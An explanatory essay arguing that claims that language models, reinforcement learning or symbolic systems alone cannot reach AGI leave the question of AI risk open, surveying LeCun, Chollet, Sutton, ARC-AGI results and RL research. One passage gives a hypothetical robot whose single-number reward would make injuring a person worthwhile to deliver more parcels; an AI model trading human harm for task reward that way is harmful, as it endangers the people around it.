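# Why "this component alone cannot reach AGI" arguments often miss the risk question

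## The argument and the steps it leaves out

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. Researchers have long disagreed about which technique, if any, will lead to it. Many think language models, the most successful technique of recent years, will never get there by themselves, and others have the same doubts about reinforcement learning or programs that follow explicit rules. Some people conclude from these doubts that the danger from AI is small or at least a long way off, but that is a separate claim that needs its own support.

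A few terms first. A language model (often LLM, for "large language model") is a neural network, meaning a web of adjustable numerical connections, that developers first train to predict text and usually train further afterwards. Most leading models are transformers, a network design from 2017 with an "attention" mechanism that picks out the parts of the input that matter most. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and reward: the model tries something, a person or a program scores the result, and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A symbolic system is a program that works by explicit rules on explicit symbols, such as a logic solver or ordinary computer code. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts and a plan of work. Each of these can be one component of a larger system. (RL is strictly a method and not a part,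 but people argue about it in the same way.)

Definitions of AGI vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines it as a hypothetical "model or system" that does at least as well as people at all, or nearly all, cognitive tasks. Because this definition includes systems, an assembly of parts that performed this well would count as AGI even if no single part did.

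Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), gives the popular argument in brief: language models can never be AGI, so AGI needs a "new paradigm", so it is too far off to worry about. With the gaps filled in, and with C standing for whichever component the speaker has in mind, it goes like this:

1. Component C cannot reach AGI by itself.
2. (Usually unstated.) No system that contains C plus other parts that exist, or will soon exist, can reach AGI either.
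3. (Usually unstated.) Serious harm from AI requires AGI.

Therefore the risk of serious harm is small or distant.

Step 1 is the insufficiency claim. It can be true while the conclusion is false, and this can happen in two ways.

Suppose step 2 fails. A language model may make mistakes in long multiplication, but a scaffold can pass the problem to a calculator, and the combined system then gets it right. The model's unaided arithmetic is a poor guide to what that system can do. Whatever language models lack for AGI may be much harder to add than a calculator. Still, a component's limit applies to the whole system only if the other components cannot make up for it.

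Or suppose step 2 holds but step 3 fails. Then nobody builds AGI for a long time, but systems well short of it still do great damage, perhaps because people have connected them to things that matter. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023) that "the critical variable is not intelligence but power". In practice, power often means access.

So the conclusion needs both of the unstated steps. Step 2 also makes step 1 unnecessary, because if C cannot reach AGI with help, it cannot reach AGI without help. Step 1 alone is at most some evidence for step 2.

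Another problem with step 2 is that it covers only systems that contain C. Steven Byrnes, in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), thinks that language models will never become "transformative AI", his term for AI that would radically change the world. He expects transformative AI to come from other algorithms and to be very dangerous. His worry would stand even if step 2 were true of language models. To cover his case, step 2 would have to be the claim that nobody will soon build AGI, with or without C. That is a forecast about a whole field of research, and the limits of one component are a small part of the evidence for it.

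The insufficiency claim is also easy to confuse with the claim that language models have stopped improving. In a June 2026 note, Byrnes regretted having used the word "plateau" for his view. He points out that each new version of the chess engine Stockfish easily beats the one before, and chess engines are still not going to take over the world. Language models might likewise keep getting better at some things and stay bad at others that matter more. If that is the claim, a new record on a test does not refute it. But the claim also gives no reason to think that the records will stop, or that the things language models do well are harmless.

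### How much hangs on "alone"

"Language models alone cannot reach AGI" has at least three readings:

- The present design, made bigger, will not reach AGI.
- No transformer trained on text prediction will reach AGI, though a transformer trained on other kinds of data or toward other goals might.
- No language model of any kind will reach AGI, whatever its architecture and however its developers train it.

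A reader's comment under Byrnes's essay draws nearly the same distinctions, except that the commenter's third position is limited to transformer-based language models. The commenter adds that the right response depends on why one thinks current models fall short, and that "LLMs versus not LLMs" is too coarse to capture those reasons.

On the narrow reading, step 1 is easy to defend because it concerns a single recipe, but step 2 is very hard because it requires ruling out every variation on the recipe and every tool and partner. On the broad reading, step 2 has less to cover, but step 1 is very hard to show because it includes training methods that nobody has tried. It is a mistake to defend the narrow version and then take reassurance from the broad one, because they are different claims.

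If developers train a language model further with RL and then give it a code interpreter, a program that runs whatever code the model writes, is the result still a language model alone?

Whether the claim covers a model trained with RL depends on the reading. RL adjusts the connections inside the network and adds no new part, so the result is still one model and the third reading covers it. The second reading, taken strictly, does not, because the model has now trained toward something other than predicting text. People can disagree about how much RL it takes to put a model outside the second reading. Byrnes, who thinks RL is necessary for dangerous capability, refused in 2023 to count RL from human feedback, the kind that made chatbots polite and helpful, because it was "just a fine-tuning step". That was a fair description of the models at the time, but Bengio and colleagues report that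 from January 2025 improvements came increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training, including RL, and from extra computing power at the time of use.

The code interpreter is a clearer case, since it is a separate program. Bengio and colleagues distinguish an AI model, such as GPT-5, from an AI system, such as ChatGPT, which joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other software. By that definition, a model with an interpreter is a system. Marcus goes further in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026). He argues that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is "NOT a pure LLM" but neurosymbolic, meaning that it combines neural networks with symbolic systems. His evidence is leaked source code, including a central file of 3,167 lines, much of it if-then rules with 486 branch points. He also argues that a model that calls code hands an important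 part of the work to symbolic AI.

Counting branches does not show how much the rules contribute. Someone would have to run an ablation, which means removing the rules and measuring what the agent loses. Marcus's standard is also broad enough to count a great deal of ordinary software as neurosymbolic. But if he is right about where the line falls, the claim that language models alone are insufficient does not apply to Claude Code and offers no reassurance about it. The same is true of most AI products people use, since they also count as neurosymbolic by his standard.

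### Five ways of combining parts

Step 2 is a claim about combinations. There are at least five kinds, though it is easy to think only of a model with some tools attached.

Developers can combine components during training. For example, a language model attempts many maths problems, a separate program checks the answers, and reinforcement learning rewards the correct ones. The checker shapes the model but isn't part of the finished product, which is a single neural network.

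Components can be used together, as when a model writes a short program, an interpreter runs it, and the model reads the result and continues.

AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, can work together. In 2026, Fast Company Middle East reported on Fugu, a product from the Tokyo startup Sakana AI that coordinates several leading models. Some researchers think general capability could first appear in a network like this, where no single member is an AGI. They call this possibility patchwork AGI.

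A person can supply what the model lacks, such as hands and a laboratory. If that person has little training, the model can tell them what to do next, and together they may manage what neither could alone. "Uplift studies" measure how much the model helps by comparing people who have it with people who have, for example, only the internet. Bengio and colleagues note that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

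Finally, systems can combine in succession, when one helps to build the next. A language model might write the code for experiments that teach researchers how to build something very different. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers increasingly use AI to speed up AI research, though how far this goes is disputed. Unlike in other combinations, the later system need not contain the earlier one. Step 2, as people would usually state it, therefore does not cover this case, and a component that could never be part of an AGI might still help researchers build one sooner.

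### Four questions that get run together

Much of the confusion comes from treating four questions as one:

1. Is C enough for AGI by itself?
2. Is some combination enough?
3. When will it arrive?
4. How much harm could AI do, before then or afterwards?

An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades, thinks it will probably take more than scaling up current language models. Fast Company Middle East reports that he is also optimistic that it could emerge within the next few years. He therefore answers "no" to the first question while saying, on the third, that AGI could come soon. Sarah Constantin called an essay "Why I am not an AI doomer", but according to Byrnes, she accepts that AGI is possible and would by default kill everyone. She disputes only that it will come soon and by scaling language models. The title suggests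 an answer to the fourth question, but her disagreement is about the first and third, and Byrnes thinks she should have chosen a different title.

Many of the people who claim that a component is insufficient offer this as a reason to combine it with others, which conflicts with step 2, or at least with any version of it that reaches far into the future. In a statement quoted in *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, Chollet, who created the Keras software library for deep learning, says that language models cannot adapt to novelty, "at least until you start" using them in a search loop, among other things. According to *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he favors combining deep learning with program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to fit a problem. Wellesley College's *AI Learning Efficiency* says that bigger language models will not produce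 AGI, but suggests that attaching a language model to a "world model", one that has learned from several senses how its surroundings behave, might be a way forward. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* says that researchers who doubt that current methods are sufficient think those methods need to be supplemented with others. These examples don't show that the combinations would work, or work soon, but anyone who cites these people in support of step 1 cannot assume that they also accept step 2.

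Experts who doubt that scaling will produce AGI do not seem to consider the question of risk settled. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 experts for its report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025). In the passage that *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* quotes, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. That wording is closest to the narrow reading of "alone", and the report is from March 2025, a long time ago in this field. According to TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, 77% in the same survey prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly, but 70% opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms were in place. Respondents seem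 to take risk seriously without being alarmed enough to stop the research.

Marcus is another mixed case. In a 2023 essay, he called language models an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI and also warned about unreliable systems in wide use. A couple of months later he told Jammot (2023), in *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, that he was not personally that concerned about extinction, "at least for now". That judgment covers only one kind of harm, and he based it on the scenarios not being concrete enough, not on the limits of language models.

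Byrnes takes the most strongly opposing view. When an imagined questioner in his dialogue asks whether a limit on language models would show that worries about AI catastrophe are wrong, he answers "no, a million times no". He writes that he would probably be slightly less worried if he thought the most LLM-like systems on his list were enough for transformative AI.

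## The case that language models alone are not enough

The best-known critics of language models include people who helped build modern AI. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's top prize, for work on neural networks. Richard Sutton won the 2024 award for reinforcement learning. François Chollet designed ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests. Four leading AI companies reported scores on it in 2025, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's contest. The three disagree about what language models lack, but all think machines can reach human-level intelligence by some other route.

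### LeCun: the wrong data and the wrong predictions

LeCun's most quoted argument compares the amount of data that a large language model and a young child take in. The model trains on about 30 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), at about 3 bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun assumes the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second.

- Text: 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes
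- Vision: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A small child has taken in about as much data through the eyes alone as the largest models get from text. A person would need around 400,000 years to read that much text, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) gives an older version that assumed each nerve fiber carried ten times as much data and the training text was smaller. In that version, the child took in 50 times as much data as the language model. LeCun's conclusion does not really depend on the child receiving more data, because his point is that video holds information about how the world behaves that people rarely write down. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, which LeCun considers an advantage because repetition gives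 a learner regularities to find.

Children born blind are a problem for the argument because they miss nearly all of this data and still grow up with ordinary intelligence, although they do have touch, hearing and a body to move. Counting words instead of bytes also changes the comparison. Frank (2023) put a rough upper limit on the language a child hears at a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens has had about 500,000 times as much. Perhaps children make up the difference with their other senses, as LeCun's view would suggest, or perhaps brains learn more from any kind of data.

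In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with Manyika, LeCun makes a technical case that does not depend on the byte count. A language model does not have to predict the exact next word, because it can give every word in a finite vocabulary a probability. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. Engineers have tried cutting video into small patches and treating the patches as words, but LeCun says this "doesn't work that well", because a frame contains many details that the earlier frames do not determine.

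LeCun's alternative is JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture). One network turns the input into an abstract summary, and another predicts the next summary instead of the next image. Training pushes the summary to keep what is predictable and drop the rest. He compares this to the gas law, which predicts pressure from temperature and ignores the individual molecules. Training can fail if the first network produces the same summary for every input, because prediction then becomes easy but useless.

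LeCun wants to use this machinery to build a world model, which predicts how an imagined action would change the current state of the world. A system with a good world model can plan by searching for actions that lead to a goal. He says that "there's no search in a pure LLM". Some systems do search, by having a language model write many candidate answers and a second network choose among them, but he calls these "no longer pure LLMs", so this part of his case does not apply to them. He also complains that developers patch weaknesses by training on experts' answers, when there are always more questions than experts can cover.

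LeCun's public statements in 2026 were blunter. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him calling the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He also said that almost no current AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, which "might be dangerous". In October, he granted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). In late November, he was still saying that training on written data alone would never produce human-level intelligence, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026).

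That last claim is narrower than it sounds, because leading models already train on images as well as text. LeCun's objection to predicting every detail would still apply to them, but the argument that text contains too little information about the world applies much less.

Yann LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, and his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models. At Brown, he said that within five years researchers might, at best, be convinced they were on a good path.

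### Chollet: stored skill and new problems

Chollet's argument starts from a definition of AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", which ARC Prize, the foundation behind his tests, gives in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By this standard, a system with many skills may not be very intelligent, because it may have needed enormous amounts of training to learn each one. Chollet thinks the industry's focus on size has blurred the difference between memorized skill and general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*.

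His tests therefore use puzzles that a model should not have seen before. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few examples of colored grids changed by a hidden rule, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. For years language models got much bigger while their scores hardly moved, and in 2024 GPT-4o still scored about 5% on the first version. In December of that year, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%.

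Chollet inferred that OpenAI had added something new to o3, because more text and bigger networks had barely helped before. He therefore did not take o3's success as proof that language models had been enough all along. He guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning while it worked, guided by some kind of evaluator. This would be a form of program search, with each chain acting as a small program written in ordinary language.

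Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* quotes Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher who disagreed. McAleese described o3's predecessor as "just an LLM trained with RL" and said that o3 took the RL further. If McAleese is right, more training of a single network fixed a weakness that Chollet had attributed to a missing component. The claim that language models alone are not enough also becomes impossible to refute if its defenders treat every success as evidence that the system was no longer just a language model.

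In the abstract of a talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), Chollet still held that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization". *ARC Prize 2025* argues that the newer reasoning models were still limited by how well their training covered the relevant knowledge.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests this more directly. It puts the player in a simple video game without instructions, and the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games. Particle's *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* gives the best launch score for a leading model as 0.37%, and ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 some weeks later. The scores below, from ARC Prize's *Results*, show how quickly that changed.

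| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| November 5 | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The last column mixes different test conditions. ARC Prize's standard scaffold lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. A second scaffold uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest GPT-6 model, scored 62.7% with the first and 99.9% with the second. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% with the standard scaffold, which discarded its reasoning after every action, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains.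 The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is therefore 7.8% with 62.7%, which is still a large improvement in eight weeks. It also reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a scaffold built by Nvidia.

GPT-6 Astra also learned the games quickly, needing fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels with the second scaffold. It recorded each game's rules in its own compact notation, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) took this as vindication of his long-standing argument for symbolic world models. The cheapest full run cost $17,332. Even spread over all 135 games in the benchmark, that is several times what ARC Prize paid its human testers per game.

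Chollet had expected models to need about a year to master ARC-AGI-3, but they took roughly half that. He then brought his AGI forecast forward, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real life mostly lacks. Chollet's distinction still matters. Inkling 2 Small, for example, does very well on the two older tests but fails almost completely on the new one, although the choice of scaffold may explain part of the gap.

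Chollet's lab, Ndea, is working on the mix of deep learning and program synthesis that he favors. The Decoder reports that the system would add useful building blocks to a library as it solves problems, then reuse them. Neural networks would guide the choice of which programs to try.

### Sutton: no goals and no experience

Sutton thinks language models learn from the wrong source. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview, he says that they "are about mimicking people". They train on text that records what people said in some situation, whereas an agent trained by reinforcement learning learns from the results of its own attempts. Sutton argues that without a reward there is no fact about which answer is right, and so nothing that counts as knowledge.

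Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, suggested that a language model does have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton answered that a goal has to involve changing the world, and that predicting tokens does not influence them. Patel then pointed to models that had learned to solve Olympiad mathematics problems through RL. Sutton accepted that such a model could have the goal of finding a proof, but he considers mathematics a special case because its rules are known in advance. Nobody can give an agent the rules of the physical world in the same way, so it has to learn them.

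Sutton also objects that language models stop learning once they are in use. Their weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection, stay fixed. He thinks this cannot work because the world is far too big for developers to teach a model everything beforehand. A new employee, for example, has to learn what a particular client wants and how a particular office works. Patel replied that models do adapt within a conversation, for instance by dropping an approach that is failing.

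The ARC-AGI-3 results give Patel's reply some support. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra, which could run its own code, wrote a program to check its predictions about a game against what happened. That is close to the kind of prediction Sutton said language models could not make. But whatever Astra learned went into notes and code, and its weights did not change.

Patel also asked why developers could not start with a language model and add learning from experience. Sutton conceded that there is "never any reason why that has to be bad". But he objected that it has always turned out badly in practice, because researchers become attached to human knowledge and then lose to methods that make better use of computing power. This argument from the history of AI is much weaker than a claim that the combination cannot work.

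*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* accepts that a system built for continual learning might turn out better, but objects that Sutton uses words like "goal" in ways that few other people do. On a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel said he expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors based on Sutton's vision.

Sutton is now trying to build that vision at a company called Oak Lab. The agent he described to Patel has four parts: one chooses actions, one estimates how well things are going, one works out the current situation, and one predicts what each action will lead to. The main obstacle is "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on a new example damages what the network had already learned. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls this "totally curable". His cure is to give every weight its own learning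 speed, so that most weights barely change, and to keep adding and testing new random units.

Khurram Javed, his co-founder, says in the same conversation that developers could use these algorithms to train a new foundation model (the kind of large general-purpose model behind today's chatbots), but could not simply add them to an existing one. He adds that the coding company Cursor already updates its autocomplete model with user data, in large batches. So a language model's weights do not have to stay fixed, and Sutton's strongest objection is partly to how companies currently train and release these models. Sutton calls language models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" that covers perhaps a quarter of intelligence, and he thinks the rest is "within reach".

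### What the AAAI survey measured

Doubts about scaling are common among less famous researchers too. But the 76% in the AAAI survey were judging "scaling up current AI approaches", not just language models. The headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* narrowed the result to language models, but the article itself used the broader wording.

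The difference matters because "current AI approaches" covers much more than language models, while "scaling up" excludes adding anything new. A researcher who expected AGI next year from a language model combined with a new kind of planner could still have answered "very unlikely".

About two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in universities, 19% were in corporate research, and around a fifth of all respondents were students. They chose which topics to answer, and only slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, for example, so the 76% probably describes a smaller group than the full 475. Of those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning, which suggests that many had combinations of techniques in mind. AAAI published the survey a year before ARC-AGI-3 existed.

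### How the "never" claims have fared

Critics of language models have often been wrong when they named a specific task that the models would not be able to do. In a January 2022 podcast, LeCun said that no text explains that an object resting on a table moves when you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. By 2023, language models were answering correctly when asked what happens to the object.

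The critics have acknowledged some surprises. LeCun told Manyika that he had not expected this kind of learning by prediction to succeed mainly with language. Sutton told Patel that language had "seemed different" from the problems neural networks were good at. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize guessed that people would keep their advantage in learning a game in few moves, but GPT-6 Astra proved that guess wrong within six months.

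These failed claims should lower anyone's confidence in the next one like them. They are weaker evidence against the theories behind the claims, since the tasks that AI turned out to be able to do were questions in text or games with fixed rules, and LeCun now says that language models do well on predictable sequences. His explanation would be more convincing if he had given it beforehand. The record is also biased, because people enjoy collecting failed "never" claims and seldom count the ones that held up. Optimists have been wrong too. LeCun said at Brown that for 70 years AI had always been harder than researchers thought.

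Some of the limits were still visible in late 2026. The Next Web reports that GPT-6 Astra gave made-up answers at a rate of 51% on a knowledge test by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, down from 92% for the model before it. Most models still do not update their weights as they work. The clearest gap is still in the physical world. In October LeCun pointed out that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, but nobody had built a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could, or a robot that can do a new job without training for it.

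## The same case against reinforcement learning and symbolic systems

Researchers have made much the same argument about reinforcement learning and, decades before modern language models existed, about symbolic systems. The critics were largely right about each component by itself, but both later became useful inside larger systems.

### The problem of rare rewards

An RL agent learns by comparing scores, so it learns nothing until one attempt scores differently from the others. Suppose a task takes n steps, the agent can choose among b actions at each step, and only one sequence of actions earns a reward. An agent acting at random needs about bⁿ attempts on average to find that sequence. With 4 actions and 10 steps, that is about a million attempts, which a computer can manage in a simple game. But if the agent is writing text from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, finding one particular 20-token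 answer takes about 10⁹⁴ attempts.

Researchers call this the sparse-reward problem. It is milder when many different sequences earn a reward or when the agent scores points along the way. If a score after every step showed whether the choice was right, the agent in the simple game would need at most 40 tries, but someone would have to work out how to score each step. Self-play also avoids the problem. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from scratch by playing itself, and every game has a winner, so every game gave it a result to learn from.

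Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) recalls that in 2016 LeCun compared intelligence to a cake. Most of the cake was unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabeled data. Learning from labeled examples was the icing, and reinforcement learning (RL) was only the cherry. His slides for *A Path to AI* (2017) explain these proportions by how much information each method gives the machine. A reward provides a few bits now and then, and a label provides 10 to 10,000 bits per example. Predicting the next frames of a video provides millions, though he warned that those bits are unreliable. He added that this was "not a jab at RL", which his lab at Facebook used.

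### Is reward enough?

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) defended the opposite view in *Reward is enough*. They proposed that abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence all serve to maximize reward. An agent rewarded only for finding food, for instance, would do better if it could also see, remember and cooperate. Powerful RL agents could therefore be "a solution to artificial general intelligence", in the words of Wang's slides on the paper. Sutton, the critic of language models, was one of the four researchers who proposed the hypothesis.

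*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew et al., 2021) disputes the assumption that the reward can be a single number. Silver and colleagues had written that one number can stand for a weighted combination of goals. But in a simple weighted sum, enough of one thing makes up for any amount of harm to another. A robot that earns a point per parcel and loses 100 points for injuring someone scores higher if the injury lets it deliver 101 more parcels. Vamplew and colleagues prefer agents that keep several rewards separate, and warn that an AGI trained on a single number would carry unacceptable risks of unsafe behavior. Their argument that reward alone is insufficient therefore gives little reason to worry less about AGI.

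TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects instead that the hypothesis is "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and comes without specific evidence. Even if reward is enough in principle, the practical obstacle remains, because learning could still take 10⁹⁴ attempts.

### A head start from text

Pretraining on text can give RL plenty of successes to learn from. If a model picks the right next step with probability p, it gets through n steps with probability pⁿ. For a model that picks at random, p is 1 in 50,000. If pretraining raises p to 0.9, the model completes a 20-step solution about 12% of the time.

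*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) argues that there are so many possible texts that RL from scratch would almost never earn a reward, whereas a pretrained model writes reasonable answers from the start. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, was among the first large-scale uses of RL for reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek then matched it with R1, and showed that RL could be applied directly to a pretrained model without first training it on worked solutions.

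DeepSeek's method, which many others adopted, is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same problem, say eight, and a checking program gives 1 to each correct answer and 0 to the rest. The training procedure subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. If two of the eight answers are correct, each gets about +1.73 and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. Training then makes answers like the correct ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely.

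Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if all eight answers are wrong, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. So the sparse-reward problem returns on exactly the problems the model cannot yet solve.

### Does RL add ability or sharpen it?

This raises the question of whether RL teaches a language model anything new. Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model gets right at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliable the model is, and pass@k for a large k is closer to what it can do at all. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable connections) and tested it on competition mathematics problems that it had not trained on:

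| RL training | Right on a single attempt | Right at least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL nearly tripled the model's success on a single attempt, but the range of problems it could solve at all got slightly smaller. On a 30-problem competition paper, another RL-trained model solved 19 problems, all of them among the 23 that its base model (the model before RL) could solve. Yue's team found the same pattern in programming and in problems with pictures. They concluded that RL had made models better at finding solutions already within their reach. Training on a stronger model's worked solutions, known as distillation, did widen the range of problems a model could solve.

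One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right number by bad reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, had another language model grade the reasoning as well as the answer. The RL-trained model then scored higher at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The grader was a fairly small model, although they checked some of its judgments by hand. But guessing does not explain all of Yue's team's results. They read the base model's solutions to 25 grade-school problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. In programming, it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of tests by luck.

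Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025; a different Yue), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offered a way to reconcile the results. They trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had been trained on. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations, and on those RL improved only the single-attempt score. But when they ran RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model solved only occasionally, pass@128 rose by as much as 42%, and the model also got better at problems with up to 20 operations. However, RL could not extend a skill to a new type of story problem unless pretraining had included a small amount of that type, about 1% of the data.

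Most of the 2026 results fit this account, in which RL adds ability near the edge of what a model can already do and sharpens existing ability elsewhere. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, used RL to train a model with a search tool. The trained model made a small gain on questions where the second search depends on the result of the first. It solved 5 problems out of 100 that the base model had failed in all 64 attempts, and lost 1. On mathematics without the tool, which was not part of the training, it gained 3 and lost 3. *KARL* (2026) reports a bigger effect for another search agent, which scored higher with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen.

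Cai and colleagues tried to extend the range of problems models can solve by giving them a few worked solutions to problems at or just beyond their reach, then using RL to make the new skills reliable. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RL left it almost unchanged. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied RL to a much larger model, with a trillion parameters. Its pass@1024 rose early in training and then leveled off, while its single-attempt score kept climbing. They still describe what a model learned in pretraining as a "rigid upper bound".

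The strongest recent evidence for the skeptical side is Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), which compared 20 RL-trained models with the models they started from. Much of the improvement came from finishing an answer within the length limit, and most of the rest from getting answers right more often. Solving problems the starting model had failed to solve added at most 2.1 points. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL could teach a model to chain more steps together if earlier training had included short chains, but could not teach the skill from scratch. Yang's largest model had 32 billion parameters, and most studies in this debate used smaller ones, so the results may not hold for the leading systems. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026) still called the question a "live argument".

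Whether RL creates new abilities or only sharpens existing ones may matter less for assessing risk than the amount of research on the question suggests. If a model gives 256 answers and only one is right, they are not much use to a person who can't tell which one it is. A model that is right the first time is far more useful, for good or ill. Reliability also compounds over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time, and can't recover from mistakes, completes a 50-step task about once in 200 tries. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. So RL could turn a harmless agent into a dangerous one even if it only sharpened existing abilities.

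A more serious limit is that the method needs a way to check answers. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes it as "fundamentally constrained" to tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming, where a program can check them. Those programs are symbolic systems, which had failed to meet much larger expectations.

### Common sense, written by hand

In the early 1960s the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate its AI program. According to Brey (2001), he concluded in his report that the work had solved certain kinds of problems but had given no insight into intelligence itself. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who led the program, objected strongly, but RAND released the report.

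Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that explicit rules leave out three things people do when they think: keep a vague awareness of the background, tell the essential from the incidental, and tolerate ambiguity. He thought programmers could handle two of four types of intelligent activity, but that major progress on the other two must await "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only existing example. So he doubted one route to machine intelligence but left another open. Today's neural networks are loosely based on the brain but run on ordinary digital computers, so it is debatable whether they are what he had in mind.

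The problem Dreyfus identified became known as brittleness. A rule-based program fails when a situation falls outside its rules. A rule that birds can fly needs exceptions for penguins, birds with broken wings, birds in small cages and so on, and nobody can list them all. People rely on common sense instead. In a 1998 lecture, *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, Dreyfus blamed this "commonsense knowledge problem" for the field's disappointments.

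Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to try to solve the problem by writing the common sense down. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reported that 100 person-years of work had produced about a million handwritten statements, or roughly 40 per person per working day. Yuxi Liu's history of the project, quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025), puts the eventual total at about 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or around $7 per statement.

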